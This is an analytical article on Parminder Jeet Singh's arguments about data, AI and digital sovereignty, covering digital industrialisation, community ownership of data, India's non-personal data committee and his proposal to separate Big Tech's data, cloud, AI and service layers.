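# Parminder Jeet Singh on data, AI and digital sovereignty

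## Singh's career and his case for digital industrialisation

Parminder Jeet Singh is a researcher on digital society and a former executive director of IT for Change, an Indian non-governmental organisation. He writes about the control of data, digital platforms and artificial intelligence (AI), mostly from the standpoint of developing countries. He mainly argues that whoever controls a society's data controls the intelligence that will run its economy. He concludes that poorer countries need an industrial policy for data, as they once needed one for factories.

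According to the World Economic Forum's profile *Parminder Jeet Singh* (2024), Singh led IT for Change until recently. The organisation works on the social effects of digital technology, in India and abroad. He advised the UN Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and civil society discuss internet policy, and sat on UN committees on improving that forum and on new arrangements for global internet policy. In India he was a member of the government's Committee of Experts on Data Governance Framework. He later joined the task force on digital public infrastructure of Think20, a network of think tanks that advises the G20. Some of his work is co-written, including a 2020 policy brief on data sharing that IT for Change's publication list *Parminder Jeet Singh* credits to him and Anita Gurumurthy.

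He set out the theory behind all this work in *Digital Industrialisation in Developing Countries* (2017), a paper for the Commonwealth Secretariat in London. Its footnotes cite press reports from November 2017, so he must have finished it near the end of that year. He thanks his colleagues for their part in it, but the draft that IT for Change sent to a UN expert group in April 2018 carries a note attributing the views to him alone. The South Centre, a think tank that developing countries set up for themselves, reprinted the policy recommendations that July as *Digital economy policies for developing countries* (2018).

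### From software to digital intelligence

Steam and electricity moved physical power from human and animal bodies into machines, and Singh argues that digital systems do the same with intelligence. He uses "digital intelligence" to mean the insight, including AI, that companies derive from data and use to direct an economic sector. Digital industrialisation means using public policy to help build a domestic economy of businesses that run on data and digital intelligence. In his view, platforms organise production in the digital economy as factories did in the industrial economy.

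He divides the history of the industry into three phases. In the software phase, companies such as Microsoft and Oracle sold stand-alone programs. In the internet phase, Google and Facebook offered applications over a network and grew dominant because each new user made the service more valuable to the others. These companies then found that their networks also produced large amounts of personal and social data, which became the main source of their power. This began the digital phase, in which Amazon, Uber and Airbnb are the model cases. While search and social media had transformed information and communication, companies of the digital phase reorganise shopping, transport and lodging, and Singh expected farming, health, education and manufacturing to follow.

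Singh uses this division to decide where a developing country should spend its effort. A software company writes a program once and sells it almost anywhere at little extra cost. Few countries can match that, and Singh mentions unsuccessful attempts at an operating system in India and a search engine in the European Union. He would leave software and most cloud computing to private companies in a global market, provided the market stays competitive. Data is different because a record of a journey, a harvest or a blood test describes a particular person or place, and the more specific it is, the more it is worth. Someone has to gather it on the spot, and governments have long done this through statistics and public records.

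This argument has a gap, because data need not stay where it originates. A foreign company can collect trip records in Bangalore and analyse them anywhere, as Singh's complaint about foreign platforms presupposes. The local origin of data gives a government leverage only if the government controls access at the source, for instance through public databases or licences. Singh conceded that the cloud market might not stay open to small companies, since cloud services were incorporating AI, which needs heavy computing and tends towards centralisation.

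Within the digital phase, Singh distinguishes narrow services from sector-wide platforms. A narrow service might be an app that links people with one chronic disease to doctors and checks their data for early warning signs. It competes on how well it uses data, so a rival with a better method can take its customers. A sector-wide platform owns the marketplace where everyone else has to trade, and its advantage comes from data that nobody else can see. More trade gives the owner more data, which it uses to make better predictions and tighten its control over prices and access, and that control attracts more trade. Investors accept years of losses to reach this position. Of the eleven Indian start-ups worth more than a billion dollars in 2016, nine were platform companies and none was a narrow digital service.

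Singh thinks central coordination of a sector is very efficient, and he likens the platform that provides it to the sector's brain. He describes the result as a post-market economy, because a company's private predictions take over work that public price signals used to do. He accepts this coordination but opposes private monopoly over it. It is less clear how far such monopolies had formed by 2017. His main Indian cases, Uber and Ola in taxis and Amazon and Flipkart in retail, were pairs of rivals that were losing their investors' money. He takes the Japanese investor SoftBank's stakes in Uber and several of its regional competitors as a sign of how valuable a monopoly would be, but an investor who didn't know which company would win might buy the same shares. The monopoly claim was a forecast based on the economics of data, with some early signs to support it.

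### Public data infrastructure

As a remedy, Singh proposes public data infrastructure, meaning shared data systems that are run or regulated in the public interest and that many businesses can use. He cites as precedents railways and telephone networks, whose early owners shut out rivals until regulators made them open up. He wants governments to work on three such systems, and takes most of his examples from India.

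The most advanced is IndiaStack, a transaction layer made up of open programming interfaces for identity, payment, signatures and document storage. It builds on Aadhaar, a biometric identity number that more than 95% of Indians had by 2017. Singh reports that Aadhaar cut what mobile companies spent on checking and signing up a new customer from about 200 rupees (roughly $3) to a few rupees.

A system for personal data would let people share their health or bank records with services they choose, through electronic consent that expires after a set time. Singh wants constitutional safeguards for this system, and he grants that many fears about surveillance through Aadhaar are legitimate.

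Core sectoral data is the information every business in a sector needs, such as credit histories in finance, or soil, pest and price data in farming. Opening it up would directly weaken the platform's advantage. For example, a lender could no longer profit from exclusive access to a credit database and would have to compete on how it uses the information.

The theory depends mostly on core sectoral data, the part with the least evidence behind it. In 2017 India's central bank was still exploring a public credit registry, and FarmerZone, a government cloud service for farm data, was still a plan. The national network that collects businesses' sales-tax returns was open only to the authorities and the taxpayer concerned. India had shown that a state can build identity and payment systems for a billion people, but not yet what happens to competition when a sector's data becomes common property.

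### Two successful models and the one he prefers

Singh considers only two digital economies successful, the American and the Chinese, and recommends neither model. The American model, as he describes it, aims for a single global market led by large companies, with free flows of data and little regulation. It works for the United States because the companies at the top are American. Businesses elsewhere get the lower-end work, such as writing code or managing the local, physical part of a foreign company's service.

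China closed off its internet for political reasons, but this also brought large economic gains, as local companies copied American applications and grew in a protected market. The state also supplied data. SenseTime, a visual recognition company, built its video analysis software with footage from the Guangzhou police. Singh would copy China's public investment in research and data systems and its support for entrepreneurs. He doubts that other countries can reproduce its huge market, single language and readily available capital. He rejects China's political control of the internet, its loose handling of personal data and its ad hoc favours to chosen companies.

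He sees the beginnings of a "mixed economy" model in India and the EU. In this model, the public sector builds data infrastructure and regulates monopolies under fixed rules. He calls it emergent and rather vague. European schemes were mostly pilot projects, and India had no overall plan. He therefore has no finished example to support his recommendation, only an argument that the model should work.

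The industrial policy that he derives from it has at least five elements:

1. laws that make electronic contracts, signatures and payments easy and safe;
2. support for start-ups and other domestic digital businesses;
3. public digital and data infrastructure;
4. regulation of digital monopolies;
5. public or community platforms in some key areas, where needed.

Alongside the list, Singh observes that late industrialisers mostly copied business models from abroad, and says digital latecomers can do the same. He wants governments to start on data systems at once, without waiting for full internet coverage, and thinks a lack of understanding and political will is a bigger obstacle than a lack of money. He also warns that digitalisation tends to favour formal businesses over informal ones, and recommends pilots and gradual introduction. He would keep countries out of e-commerce treaties until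 they have settled who owns data.

### Urban transport as an example

When a ride-hailing company enters a city, it attracts passengers with subsidised fares and drivers with bonuses. It records where people travel, when, and at what price. It uses these records to forecast demand, and sets fares and incentives by rules that neither passengers nor drivers can inspect. In 2017 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the EU's highest court, advised that Uber organises and operates urban transport rather than merely acting as an intermediary. That year, Uber and Ola drivers in Bangalore protested against one-sided changes to fares and incentives. Some tried to start a cooperative app, but Singh saw little hope for it without government support. Uber was also expanding into parcel and food delivery at the time.

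Singh states his five elements in general terms, but they are not hard to apply here. Laws for electronic contracts and payments would let a small newcomer sign up drivers cheaply. But they would help Uber just as much, so on their own they would not change the balance of power. Support for domestic business could mean financing the drivers' cooperative or encouraging established companies to go digital, as the Indian vehicle maker Ashok Leyland was doing with a platform for goods transport.

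The biggest change would come from public data infrastructure that gave every licensed operator access to pooled trip and traffic data while protecting passengers' identities. Uber would then no longer have exclusive use of the data behind its forecasts. Regulators could also ban fares below cost and require the companies to let drivers take their records to a rival app. A public platform would be the last resort, and there is a precedent in farming. By 2016 the state of Karnataka had put 105 agricultural markets on one electronic trading system. The central government then launched a national version in 21 markets and planned to reach 585 by March 2018.

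Singh asks whether spreading control of the data among many companies would be worth losing some of the system's overall efficiency, but he does not answer. The loss would matter to passengers who wait longer because five operators each see only part of the demand. Pooling the data is meant to avoid this loss, but it would work only if the pooled data were as fresh and detailed as the records a single company keeps for itself.

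### The analogy with industrialisation

Factories mattered to development largely because they moved masses of people out of farming and into more productive work. Banga, Harbansh and Singh, in *Digitalisation and structural change* (2026), looked for a similar movement in 51 economies between 1990 and 2018. (The Singh here is Surendar Singh, a different author.) They split the growth of output per worker into two parts:

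Δpₜ = Σ θᵢ,ₜ₋ₖ Δpᵢ,ₜ + Σ pᵢ,ₜ Δθᵢ,ₜ

Here pₜ is output per worker in the whole economy, pᵢ,ₜ is output per worker in sector i, θ is a sector's share of employment, and Δ is the change over k years. The first sum measures productivity growth within sectors. The second measures the effect of workers moving between sectors, which is the study's definition of structural change. For example, if a tenth of all workers move from farms, where each produces 1 unit, to services, where each produces 3, the second sum is 0.2.

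Banga and colleagues measured digitalisation by the share of the population with internet access, because developing countries have few long-run figures on anything more specific. Their benchmark regression follows each country over time and controls for foreign investment, human capital and trade in supply chains. It gives a coefficient of 0.137 on the logarithm of internet access, significant only at the 10% level. They interpret their estimates to mean that structural change rises by 0.14 to 0.18 units each time access doubles, against a sample average of 0.29% a year. That may be too high, because if the logarithms are natural, a coefficient of 0.137 implies a rise of about 0.095 units per doubling.

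Causation could also run the other way, because economies already modernising tend to adopt the internet sooner. To guard against this, they predicted each country's access from its region's average and its own past values, and obtained larger coefficients, from 0.20 to 0.34. The method assumes that internet access in neighbouring countries affects a country's structural change only through that country's own access, which regional trade makes doubtful. The effect of internet access was stronger in poorer countries.

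By contrast, the main regressions associated a ten-percentage-point increase in internet access with a 0.6 to 0.8 point decrease in manufacturing's share of employment, which averaged 11%. There was no significant effect in the 13 sub-Saharan countries taken alone.

The same three authors had already named this pattern in *Digital de-industrialization, global value chains, and structural transformation* (2023), a working paper for UNU-WIDER, the United Nations University's institute for development economics. The paper draws on the same data, so it is not independent confirmation. It also found that ten points more internet access was associated with roughly 4 to 8% more output per manufacturing worker, with smaller gains in low-income countries. Factories produce more per worker but provide a smaller share of jobs, while labour moves from farms into services. Banga and colleagues suggest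 that factory routines are easier to automate, and that cheap automation may lead rich countries to bring production closer to home. They also cite research finding that manufacturing's share of employment has risen since 2000 in many low-income countries, so the internet may be slowing the growth of industrial employment there without reversing it.

Parminder Jeet Singh's analogy between digitalisation and industrialisation holds in part. Digitalisation seems to shift labour across whole economies, most of all in poor ones. But it does not seem to bring the factory jobs that made industrialisation a way out of poverty, and many of the service jobs that replace farm work are informal and unproductive. Singh's industrial policy offers little to the people in those jobs. However, he mainly compares platform owners with factory owners as the organisers of production, and employment shares cannot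 show whether that comparison is right.

Neither paper bears on Singh's claim that countries need public data infrastructure. Internet access belongs to the layer he calls pre-digital, and nobody disputes the need for it. The papers' data do not record who holds a sector's information or whether other businesses can use it. Banga and colleagues call for a digital industrial policy, but they mainly want to tie digital policy to trade, because internet access contributed more to structural change in countries that supply inputs for other countries' exports. A test of Singh's claim would compare, for example, lending to small businesses before and after a country opens a public credit registry. Singh could not make this comparison in his paper because India's registry was still an idea when he wrote it.

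## Community ownership of data

Singh's public data infrastructure needs data that private companies hold. By 2020 the governments of Britain, France and India had published AI strategies that called for more data sharing, and they mostly hoped companies would share it voluntarily. In *Data Sharing Requires a Data Commons Framework Law* (2020), Singh and Anita Gurumurthy, his colleague at IT for Change, see little reason why companies would. Through schemes such as Facebook's Data for Good and Uber's Movement, companies release only data that does not threaten their lead over competitors. They conclude that governments must be able to compel sharing, and that governments must first settle who has a right to the data.

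Singh gives that right to the people the data describes. *Economic Rights Over Data* (Singh and Vipra, 2019) names nations, cities, villages and neighbourhoods as possible holders, along with groups of workers, traders or producers. Each would hold the primary economic rights over the data it contributes to digital platforms.

### Who owns data by default

The argument starts from four categories of data:

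| Category | What it covers | Who holds the main rights | Example from ride-hailing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Data that identifies someone | That person | A named passenger's trips |
| Public | Data that government agencies produce | The government | The city's schedule of roadworks |
| Private | Data that arises wholly or mostly inside an organisation | The organisation | The company's payroll |
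| Community | Aggregate non-personal data about a group, the things associated with it or natural phenomena | The group, in Singh's view | Average traffic speed by street and hour |

When a company strips the names from a million trip records and combines them, privacy law no longer applies, and nobody outside the company has a clear claim to the combined data. In *Economic Governance of Data*, a discussion draft, Singh and Gurumurthy (2021) warn that companies may anonymise more data simply to escape individual rights. Letting people sell their own data would not help much either. One person's record adds almost nothing to a large pool, so she would be paid little for it and feel no loss, but the pool may let a company exploit everyone like her.

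Companies own community data in practice, although no law gives it to them. They offer free or subsidised services, keep the data they gather and treat it as property. Other businesses then build on this arrangement, for instance by bringing their own data to a large company's AI tools, which makes it harder to change. Singh wants governments to act before the practice becomes something like property law.

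Singh thinks one alternative, treating data as open to all like published knowledge, would favour the companies that already have it. A newcomer cannot record millions of searches or taxi trips without a popular search engine or taxi app, and cannot build one without the data. Large companies can therefore accept open access in principle and still keep everyone else out by technical means.

This is hard to reconcile with his answer to companies that claim trade secrecy. Information that competitors can readily find out is not a trade secret, and Singh and Gurumurthy point out that the companies invite others to collect the same data. But if only a company with millions of users can record the data, competitors cannot readily find it out. Singh and Gurumurthy try to resolve this by calling such data a natural monopoly, like an electricity network, which others could duplicate only at great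 waste. That argument works for traffic speeds, which any fleet of vehicles could measure, but less well for what passengers will pay on a rainy evening, which only the company running the service sees.

Singh also has a moral argument, set out most fully in Singh and Gurumurthy (2022), in *A Primer on Data and Economic Justice*, which they wrote for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body. They concede that people mostly neither work nor create anything to produce the data about them, and these are the usual grounds for payment. But communities also receive royalties for minerals they did not make. Data has a closer tie to its community than ore has, since it would not exist without the people it describes. They propose four rights, which individuals and groups would both hold:

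- to benefit from their data and avoid economic harm;
- to access it and pass it to others;
- to appropriate representation in data, or to stay out of it;
- to take part in governing data and the systems that run on it.

The company can make a similar argument, because the records would not exist without its app either. Singh and Gurumurthy admit that the theory needs more work where several parties have competing claims.

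### Data as a common pool resource

Singh calls community data a common pool resource, a shared resource such as a pasture or fishery that is hard to fence off and that overuse depletes. The term comes from the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how herders, fishers and farmers manage such resources without privatising them or handing them to the state. Under her Institutional Analysis and Development framework, a researcher describes the resource, its users and the rules they follow, predicts how they will probably behave, and judges the results.

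Singh applied the framework to a typical digital business in a long paper, IT for Change's *Data and Digital Intelligence Common* (2019). As the 2020 brief by Singh and Gurumurthy reports, he found that exclusive corporate control performs poorly on all six of Ostrom's criteria:

1. economic efficiency;
2. fiscal equivalence, which means that people benefit in proportion to what they contribute;
3. redistributional equity;
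4. accountability;
5. conformance to the values of local people;
6. sustainability.

This is Singh's own assessment. IT for Change says he applied the framework "somewhat summarily", and the brief gives no figures or reasons for any individual criterion. The verdict on efficiency especially needs explaining, because in 2017 he called central coordination of a sector very efficient. He could still argue that the economy as a whole loses when useful data goes unused in one company, but someone would have to estimate that loss.

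A bigger problem is that copying data does not use it up. A fishery needs rules because too many boats will empty it, whereas Singh complains that too few businesses can use the data. The 2020 brief responds that data works only within larger systems, together with resources that people do compete for, and that over-exploitation, congestion and pollution can reduce its value, but it gives no examples. It cites the legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova for the claim that data is rivalrous in this way, but her 2021 paper, *Important questions to answer before talking of "data commons"*, states that data is not rival. By January 2021 Singh and Gurumurthy were themselves calling data "a non-rival good" to show that companies lose nothing by sharing it.

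Purtova distinguishes common pool resources, which have certain economic properties, from the political choice to hold something in common, which people can make about almost anything. Writers on data commons often confuse the two, and data seems to lack at least one of the economic properties. Singh can still defend community ownership as a political choice, but he then cannot simply borrow Ostrom's rules for preventing overuse. Some of them may still help, since they also deal with cooperation. The Bennett School (2020), a public policy school at Cambridge, likewise considers her design principles the right starting point for data, provided they are reinterpreted for intangible goods.

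Ostrom derived eight such principles from resources that communities had managed well. They include clear group boundaries, rules that suit local conditions, a say for those affected, monitoring by members, graduated penalties and inexpensive ways to settle disputes. *Through thick and thin* (Fia and van Maanen, 2025) notes that she warned against using them as a blueprint.

### The draft law

In January 2020 Singh and Gurumurthy outlined a "National and Community Data (Protection and Sharing) Act" for India. Their outline gives indicative provisions for a framework law, which sets general principles and leaves the details to later rules. They took the idea partly from water law, including the EU's Water Framework Directive of 2000.

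The Act would cover aggregate non-personal data from people and communities, from objects that belong to them and from natural phenomena associated with them. It would include anonymised personal data but exclude data that identifies someone and data that a business produces internally. The community would "own" the covered data in the loose sense of having the main say over how others use it and the first claim on its value. Other parties could hold lesser rights in the same data.

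A community would act through a trustee. For a city or village, the trustee could be the closest unit of government, working through a legitimately constituted body. Companies that collect the data would become its custodians and follow the trustee's rules, which might range from a duty to report what they collect to a ban on collecting some kinds of data. The nation would have overall controlling rights.

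An independent National Data Trust, with powers somewhat like a court's, would decide what data companies must share, with whom and on what terms. It could order companies to share some data for free. The Trust could require sharing on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms where a company had added value to the data. That phrase comes from patent licensing and means a reasonable price open to every eligible user. The Trust could leave other data to regulated markets. It would also build the systems for sharing data safely, and small businesses could get special treatment.

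Existing practices would stay lawful until the government made rules for a particular sector or kind of data. This would spare businesses an upheaval, but it also means passing the Act would change little by itself. Singh and Gurumurthy expected the full system to take years, if not decades.

Singh and Gurumurthy are less convincing on incentives. In 2021 they argued that compulsory sharing would not reduce the supply of data, because companies collect most of it as a by-product of their services. They would allow payment for special investments such as weather stations or satellites. But their 2020 brief had described companies as subsidising services to collect data. If that is right, a company that must share the data has less reason to subsidise the service. Singh might welcome this in ride-hailing, where he objects to fares below cost, but it could slow new services elsewhere. As a remedy,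 the 2020 brief suggests letting collectors keep some uses of the data to themselves for a limited time.

### A city's ride-hailing data

Suppose a ride-hailing company has a year of trip records from Bangalore, and a start-up wants to run shared minibuses. The start-up needs to know how many people travel between each pair of neighbourhoods at each hour. Once the company has removed the passengers' identities, these counts are community data, and the city's residents hold the primary right to them, though the company may keep using them.

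Under the draft law, the start-up could apply to the residents' trustee, probably a body set up by the municipal government. The National Data Trust would decide whether the start-up qualifies and on what terms. It might make the plain counts free and set a fair price for a version that the company had cleaned and matched to a road map. A forecast of next Friday's demand is harder to classify. Singh and Gurumurthy accept that data becomes more private as a company processes it, but do not say how much processing makes it private. Much of the commercial value lies in such forecasts, so a company would have good reason to classify as much data as possible as processed.

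It is also unclear whether the residents are the right community. The drivers produce the trips too, and Singh and Vipra count workers among the groups with rights. Residents might want to share the data widely to attract competitors and bring down fares, while drivers might want to use it to bargain for higher pay. The draft law leaves the choice of trustee to later rules.

Fia and van Maanen find that proposals for data commons often leave "community" undefined. They distinguish "thick" communities, whose members know and support one another, from "thin" ones, whose ties are looser and more contractual. They recount a debate in which Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued that Ostrom's examples of successful commons depended on stable groups with shared beliefs and direct relations. Passengers who use the same app have little of that stability, shared belief or direct contact. Ostrom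 agreed that community matters, but thought that government policy could help a community develop over time.

Singh and Gurumurthy reply that a community's boundaries only have to be good enough. A city's residents can stand in for its ride-hailing users, a parents' and teachers' association for the users of an educational service, and a region's farmers for those who supply farm data. Where the fit is imperfect, they would rely on a legal fiction, something the law treats as true because doing so is useful. A regulator would decide doubtful cases. This is a fair answer to the question of who may sign for the data, since the law treats companies as persons on similar grounds, but it does not explain how a million passengers would supervise their trustee.

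### The Gopalakrishnan committee and Indian law

Singh was one of several people who brought the idea of community data into Indian policy. In 2018 a committee on data protection under Justice B.N. Srikrishna compared data from many individuals to a common natural resource and recommended a law to protect the communities that contribute it. On 13 September 2019 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology set up another committee, under the Infosys co-founder Kris Gopalakrishnan, to study non-personal data. The ministry's memorandum, which SCC Online published, lists "Shri Parminder Jeet Singh, IT for Change" among the committee's eight members.

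The committee released its first draft in July 2020. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Expert Committee Report on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework*, the committee wanted regulation to realise the value of non-personal data and prevent harm from its use. The draft divided this data into public, community and private kinds, much as Singh had done. It also proposed a new regulator and allowed data sharing for government, public-interest and business purposes. Critics objected to compulsory sharing and to the government's power over data, according to Digital Watch's *India*.

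A revised draft in December focused on "high-value datasets", which would serve aims such as healthcare, financial inclusion and urban planning. A data trustee would request data from the companies that hold it and share the resulting dataset with organisations registered in India. PRS Legislative Research describes the permitted uses as "public good purposes", including research, innovation and better public services, and notes that the companies could receive reasonable fees. In the Bangalore example, the start-up would apply to the trustee of a transport dataset that the regulator had already approved. An Indian subsidiary of a foreign company could presumably apply as well.

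Singh and Gurumurthy trace the revised draft to principles that already govern forests, water and traditional knowledge, such as community rights, benefit sharing and participation. They also list a community's prior informed consent, which is not among the principles in the draft, and they suspect the committee left it out to keep regulation light. The draft also dropped the term "community data", though they think the concept remained.

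None of this has become law. ELP explains in *Contours of Personal Data under the DPDP Act 2023* (2026) that an earlier version of India's data protection bill covered non-personal data, but the Act that parliament passed in 2023 does not. In 2022 the ministry published a draft National Data Governance Framework Policy. Lele reported in *Governance policy will ensure fair access to non-personal data* that the draft concentrated on the sharing of government data. It therefore does not address what private companies must hand over. Mishra and Agarwal find in *The emerging framework for non-personal data protection in India* (2026) that India's rules on non-personal data are still mostly in policy documents. In August 2026, Panwar and Gaur still described the committee's framework as "proposed" in *Decoding Non Personal Data and Its Governance*.

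### The comparison with the EU

In January 2021 Singh and Gurumurthy compared the committee's work with the EU's draft Data Governance Act. The comparison is useful, but Singh was judging the committee's draft, which he had helped write.

The EU had earlier tried to help its industry through the Database Directive, which gave the makers of some databases a special property right over the contents. In 2005 the European Commission found that this right had "no proven impact" on the production of databases. The draft Data Governance Act instead regulated intermediaries so that people and companies could trust them with data, and it supported data cooperatives. Singh and Gurumurthy thought it would achieve little because sharing remained voluntary. A platform could refuse to deal with a cooperative, and users had no strong reason to leave services they were used to. Singh and Gurumurthy wanted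 collective rights to data and separate institutions for holding it.

Singh and Gurumurthy were more impressed by the EU's draft Digital Markets Act. It required the largest platforms to give business users access to the data they generate, including aggregated data, and barred the platforms from using that data to compete with those users. Singh and Gurumurthy suggested that a city's Uber drivers could form a cooperative under the other draft Act and use the Digital Markets Act to demand their data. They thought this would practically make the drivers co-owners of the business. That seems too hopeful, since access to data would not give drivers a share of the profits or control over the app. Neither draft expressly created the collective right that the plan relied on.

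They saw two advantages in the Indian draft, which made data sharing compulsory and let communities complain about collective harm. They also acknowledged that it did nothing for small businesses that depend on platforms, an area where the EU was ahead. The EU's approach has since become law. Mishra and Agarwal report that the Data Governance Act applies and that the Data Act, on fair access to data, has come into force. India's approach has never been tested, so nobody knows whether compulsory community sharing would produce the domestic competitors that Singh expects.

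### The state and domestic business

In India the most likely trustee for a large community is a government body. Mishra and Agarwal criticise Indian policy for paying too little attention to the consequences of the government gaining excessive power to demand data. They also doubt that anonymised data is safe, because someone can combine datasets to re-identify individuals, or profile a whole group by religion or ethnicity without identifying anyone. In Bangalore, for example, the police could use anonymous trip counts to see which neighbourhoods protesters came from.

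Singh and Gurumurthy share this fear. They reject eminent domain, a government's power to take private property in return for compensation, because the state would then own the data outright. They want officials to hold it as trustees who must answer to the community, under the public trust doctrine, and they would leave decisions to the most local body able to make them. A non-profit group associated with the community could take complaints of harm to the regulator. But the 2021 paper concedes that the Indian draft lacked adequate guidelines for all this, and that trustees or governments might abuse their power. The safeguards therefore depend on a regulator independent of the government, and the 2020 proposal to give the nation overall control makes that independence harder to secure.

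Describing data as a national resource may also mainly serve domestic companies. Kushang Mishra (not the co-author of the 2026 study) makes this criticism of the Indian state in *Data as a national asset* (2024). He cites a 2019 draft e-commerce policy that compared India's data to a coal mine to which foreigners have no claim. Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance Industries, has similarly said that Indians, not global corporations, must own India's data. Yet Meta owns part of Reliance's digital business, and Mishra sees no reason why Indian companies with the same business model as foreign ones would treat people better.

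Mishra is criticising government policy, but the criticism also applies to part of Singh's programme. Singh says he wants to build up domestic industry, and the 2021 paper would let a community give its own businesses preferential access to its data. His proposals for special terms for small firms and collective rights for drivers and traders are a better defence. But the draft law would not require a company that receives community data to lower its prices, pay its workers more or return any profits. Bangalore's residents might benefit only through competition among the companies that receive the data.

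### The semi-commons alternative

Some of these doubts came from inside IT for Change. In *Governing the abstract object of data* (June 2021), Gurumurthy and Chami wrote that natural-resource models "cannot be replicated in data", an intangible resource that "spawns multiple communities". They saw unresolved questions about who belongs to a community and who may decide for it. But Gurumurthy had co-written the 2020 brief and the January 2021 paper, and she argued for common ownership again in the 2022 primer with Singh.

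Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami propose a "semi-commons" instead. They distinguish recorded data from what people can learn from it, and argue that possessing the data should not bring exclusive rights to that knowledge. The law would entitle a company to non-exclusive use of the basic data it has collected, and entitle other users to access that data under certain conditions.

In Bangalore, the ride-hailing company would keep its trip records and the minibus start-up would have a legal way to access them. Nobody would first have to decide whether the residents or the drivers own the data. This avoids the weakest part of Singh's proposal, though someone would still have to set the conditions of access, and the affected groups would want a say in them. Gurumurthy and Chami leave open who should have rights over derived data and the intelligence companies build from it. Singh considers that intelligence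 the main source of power in a digital economy.

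## Separating the layers of Big Tech's business

Singh (2020), in *Breaking up Big Tech*, asks what governments can do once a few companies control that intelligence. He would keep four parts of a digital business in separate hands: data collection, cloud computing, AI development, and consumer services. India's Data Governance Network published the paper under his name alone, with a note that the views are the author's, but IT for Change describes it as the organisation's paper in a short summary, also titled *Breaking Up Big Tech*.

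Singh uses "Big Tech" to mean global digital monopolies such as Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Alibaba. In 2019, seven of the world's ten most valuable companies had business models centred on data. According to UN figures he cites, American and Chinese companies accounted for 90% of the market value of the 70 largest digital platforms. These figures show where investors expected profits to go more than who controlled any particular sector.

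### Dependence on a company's intelligence

Singh argued in 2017 that a platform company uses cheap services to gather a sector's data and turns the data into predictions. It uses these predictions first to coordinate the sector's businesses, then to reorganise their work and finally to control them. It shares some of the value this creates with suppliers and customers so that they stay.

Singh gives the example of food delivery. Delivery companies began as partners of restaurants and then opened "cloud kitchens", which cook only for delivery. He expects them to eventually hand the cooking to closely supervised partners and keep directing the whole business.

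People stay on any network partly because everyone else is there, but Singh thinks dependence on a company's intelligence does more to keep them. Two datasets yield more insight together than apart, which adds to the efficiency he already saw in central coordination. If a court let Uber drivers set their own fares, a driver who doesn't know where demand will rise in the next ten minutes would probably earn more by accepting Uber's suggested fare than by guessing, and so would have little reason to refuse it.

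This is plausible, but Singh calls such dependence "nearly irreversible" without measuring how often businesses switch. His closest evidence comes from India's competition authority, which noticed that sellers who dominate one shopping platform make almost no sales on others. He suspects hidden ties between those sellers and the platform. Customer reviews could have the same effect, because sellers cannot move them to another platform. Ride-hailing drivers seem less dependent on one platform, since they can run two apps on one phone.

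### Why he doubts fines and orders

Regulators have mostly relied on behavioural remedies, which order a company to act or refrain from acting in a certain way and leave its structure intact. These need constant supervision, and Singh gives three reasons why they fail in digital markets:

1. Digital businesses change too fast, and in directions that are hard to foresee.
2. Data and intelligence are largely invisible to outsiders. Companies keep them behind technical walls, and nobody has worked out how to audit them as accountants audit money.
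3. Dominance sets in quickly and is often impossible to reverse, so even a well-designed order may come too late.

Singh cites two EU cases. The European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018 over its Android phone software, and it fined Facebook €110 million in 2017 for giving misleading information about its takeover of WhatsApp. Both companies remained dominant. But the Facebook fine punished a breach of merger procedure and was not meant to change how the company competes. The Google case supports his third reason better, though an earlier or stricter order might have worked.

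Singh also thinks that regulators should divide Big Tech companies at data and intelligence, which he sees as the source of their power, rather than between running a marketplace and selling on it. Lina Khan, an American legal scholar who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, proposed the second split, which is the best-known structural remedy. India already applied such a rule to marketplaces with foreign investors, yet the leading ones in 2020 were still Amazon and Flipkart, both foreign-owned. Alibaba chooses to leave manufacturing and trading to others, yet it handled 58% of China's online sales.

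### The four layers

Singh calls the full separation of the four layers a regulatory "ideal-type", a pure model that regulators would adapt to real cases. Depending on the sector and the company's size, they might separate only two layers, or separate layers only partly. They could combine this with behavioural remedies. Google's parent company, Alphabet, works in all four layers, and its transport business illustrates the scheme.

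Singh's proposed separation begins with data. Google Maps and Android phones record where people travel and send the records to Google. Singh would have an independent data manager receive them first, through a software interface built into the app. The manager would then give Google live access for the purposes each user had agreed to. Japan had already certified "information banks" that manage personal data, and an Indian bill of 2019 provided for similar "consent managers". Using these services was optional, and Singh doubts that optional schemes can survive against companies with so many ways to reward and punish. He would make the use of data managers compulsory where necessary.

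Companies would also contribute important non-personal data, such as traffic speeds, to shared data infrastructures, which no business that uses the data could run. The legal basis would be the economic rights of individuals and communities over their data. Singh counts data localisation as another form of separation.

A software interface does not remove the need for supervision. Google needs the user's location to give directions, so someone would still have to check that it kept no copy. Singh wants regulators to "actively monitor" these arrangements, but he considers much the same task too hard for them when they use behavioural remedies. He also leaves open whether the data managers should be private, public or community bodies.

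Alphabet stores and processes data in its cloud division, which also rents computing power to other companies. For cloud services, Singh proposes cloud neutrality, modelled on net neutrality, the rule that an internet provider must treat all traffic alike. A cloud provider would supply storage and computing without access to its customers' data or anything derived from it. This is hard to ensure when the provider also offers free AI tools that need the data to work, under contracts vague enough to let it learn from that data. Singh wants regulators to separate the basic computing service from the data and AI systems that run on it. Neutral bodies would set common technical rules, as in GAIA-X, a European project to link many cloud providers.

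Later evidence supports his concern about conflicts of interest. Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, reports that one large cloud provider gave a major AI partner priority over a start-up when specialised chips were scarce. He also describes long-standing complaints that Amazon copies the products of companies that use its cloud. A neutrality rule would require Google Cloud to offer Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, and Waymo's competitors the same chips at the same price.

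In the intelligence layer, Alphabet develops AI that can interpret a street and steer a car. Singh would let it sell this AI to carmakers and taxi fleets on equal terms, but bar it from entering either business. Since its subsidiary Waymo also runs driverless taxis, Alphabet would have to give up either the taxi service or the AI that drives the cars. Uber could develop AI to run its own taxis and sell data or insights to specialised AI companies, but it could not supply AI to other fleets.

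Singh worries that a specialised AI supplier might still become too powerful, because every business in the sector would depend on it. He suggests that the users could own the AI jointly. Hospitals, for example, could keep patients' records on their own computers and build a shared model through federated learning, which sends only insights from the data to a central point. A trust would run the model, and each hospital would decide how to apply it. Or a democratically controlled public utility could supply the AI. He calls the general aim a distributed intelligence model, in which no single company owns what a society knows about itself.

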